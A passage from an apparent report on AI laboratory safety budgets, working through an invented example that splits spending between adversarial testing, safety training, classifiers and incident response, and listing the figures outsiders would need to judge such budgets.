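| Names of outside testers | No amounts | No | No |

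### A worked budget

Suppose a laboratory expects that, without further safety spending, misuse of its next model would do \$200 million of harm in a year, \$60 million to the laboratory and \$140 million to others. (The amounts are invented.) Gordon and Loeb's limit on spending would be \$22 million if the laboratory counted only its own losses and \$74 million if it counted everyone's. The laboratory sets a safety budget of \$60 million.

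The laboratory spends \$1 billion a year on running the model, so a classifier that adds 1% costs \$10 million. One that added 23.7% would cost \$237 million, which is more than all the harm it could prevent. From pilots with the exponents used earlier (0.6 for search and 0.2 for updates), the laboratory gives 75% of its training budget to search. The first draft of its budget is:

| Item | Total | Attack | Defence | Harm avoided by the last \$1 million |
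|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | \$15 million | \$15 million | \$0 | \$1.2 million |
| Safety training | \$20 million | \$15 million | \$5 million | \$1.5 million |
| Classifiers | \$10 million | \$0 | \$10 million | \$0.8 million |
| Incident response | \$15 million | \$0 | \$15 million | \$2.5 million |
| Total | \$60 million | \$30 million | \$30 million | |

The same laboratory could truthfully report that it spends 75% of its training run on attack, or 50% of its whole safety budget. Neither figure shows whether the budget is good, so the laboratory needs the last column to judge that.

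The last \$1 million spent on classifiers avoids \$0.8 million of harm, while the last \$1 million spent on incident response avoids \$2.5 million. Moving \$1 million from classifiers to incident response would therefore reduce expected harm by about \$1.7 million. The laboratory could free the money by running the larger classifier on fewer conversations. It should keep moving money until the last \$1 million avoids about the same amount of harm in each area, and measure again after each move because the returns will change.

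The case for incident response depends on the laboratory being able to stop the harm. If half of the harm it hoped to prevent through incident response were irreversible, the last \$1 million spent there would prevent only \$1.25 million of harm. Additional money would then be better spent on safety training, unless the laboratory could remove the dangerous permission altogether.

The column is hard to fill in for testing before release, because a test prevents harm only if the laboratory acts on the result. If the release date is fixed and no money remains for repairs, even an excellent test is worth very little. The laboratory could estimate the value of past tests by counting the findings that led to a change in the model, its permissions or its release. The \$15 million for testing should also include the reserve for a second evaluation after any repairs.

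The columns need to be in dollars, since testing and response consist largely of people's work.

### What an outsider would need to see

To calculate the split, an outsider would need to know how much compute the same training run used for search and for updates. The laboratory would also have to state how it counted answers that both sides used, and how many models it divided the attacker's training compute across. For the wider budget, the outsider would need the cost of people as well as chips. If the laboratory pledged a percentage, it would have to state the total and the period so that others could check the pledge later.

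Knowing the split isn't enough to judge it. Two laboratories could both use 75% of their compute on search and get very different results because one has a better attacker. An outsider would therefore also need:

| Information | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| Failures found, and how many the laboratory trained on | Whether search has outrun updates |
| Success rates of a new attacker before and after training, at a stated attack budget | What the run achieved |
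| Refusals of plain and disguised harmless requests | What the run cost ordinary users |
| Robustness at two or more other search shares, with equal total compute | Whether a different split would have been better |
| Time from discovery of an attack to a working repair | Whether incident response deserves more money |
| Added compute per answer, and the number of answers | The yearly cost of defences that run with the model |

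The comparison with other search shares is the most important, because without it an outsider can't tell what the laboratory gave up by choosing the share it did. The comparison need not take much compute, since small pilot runs would give at least a rough answer.

Compute totals and refusal rates reveal little about how to break a model, but success rates for particular kinds of attack could show attackers where to start. A laboratory could publish the totals and let an independent auditor check the detailed results and whether the tests used attacks that the defender had never trained against.
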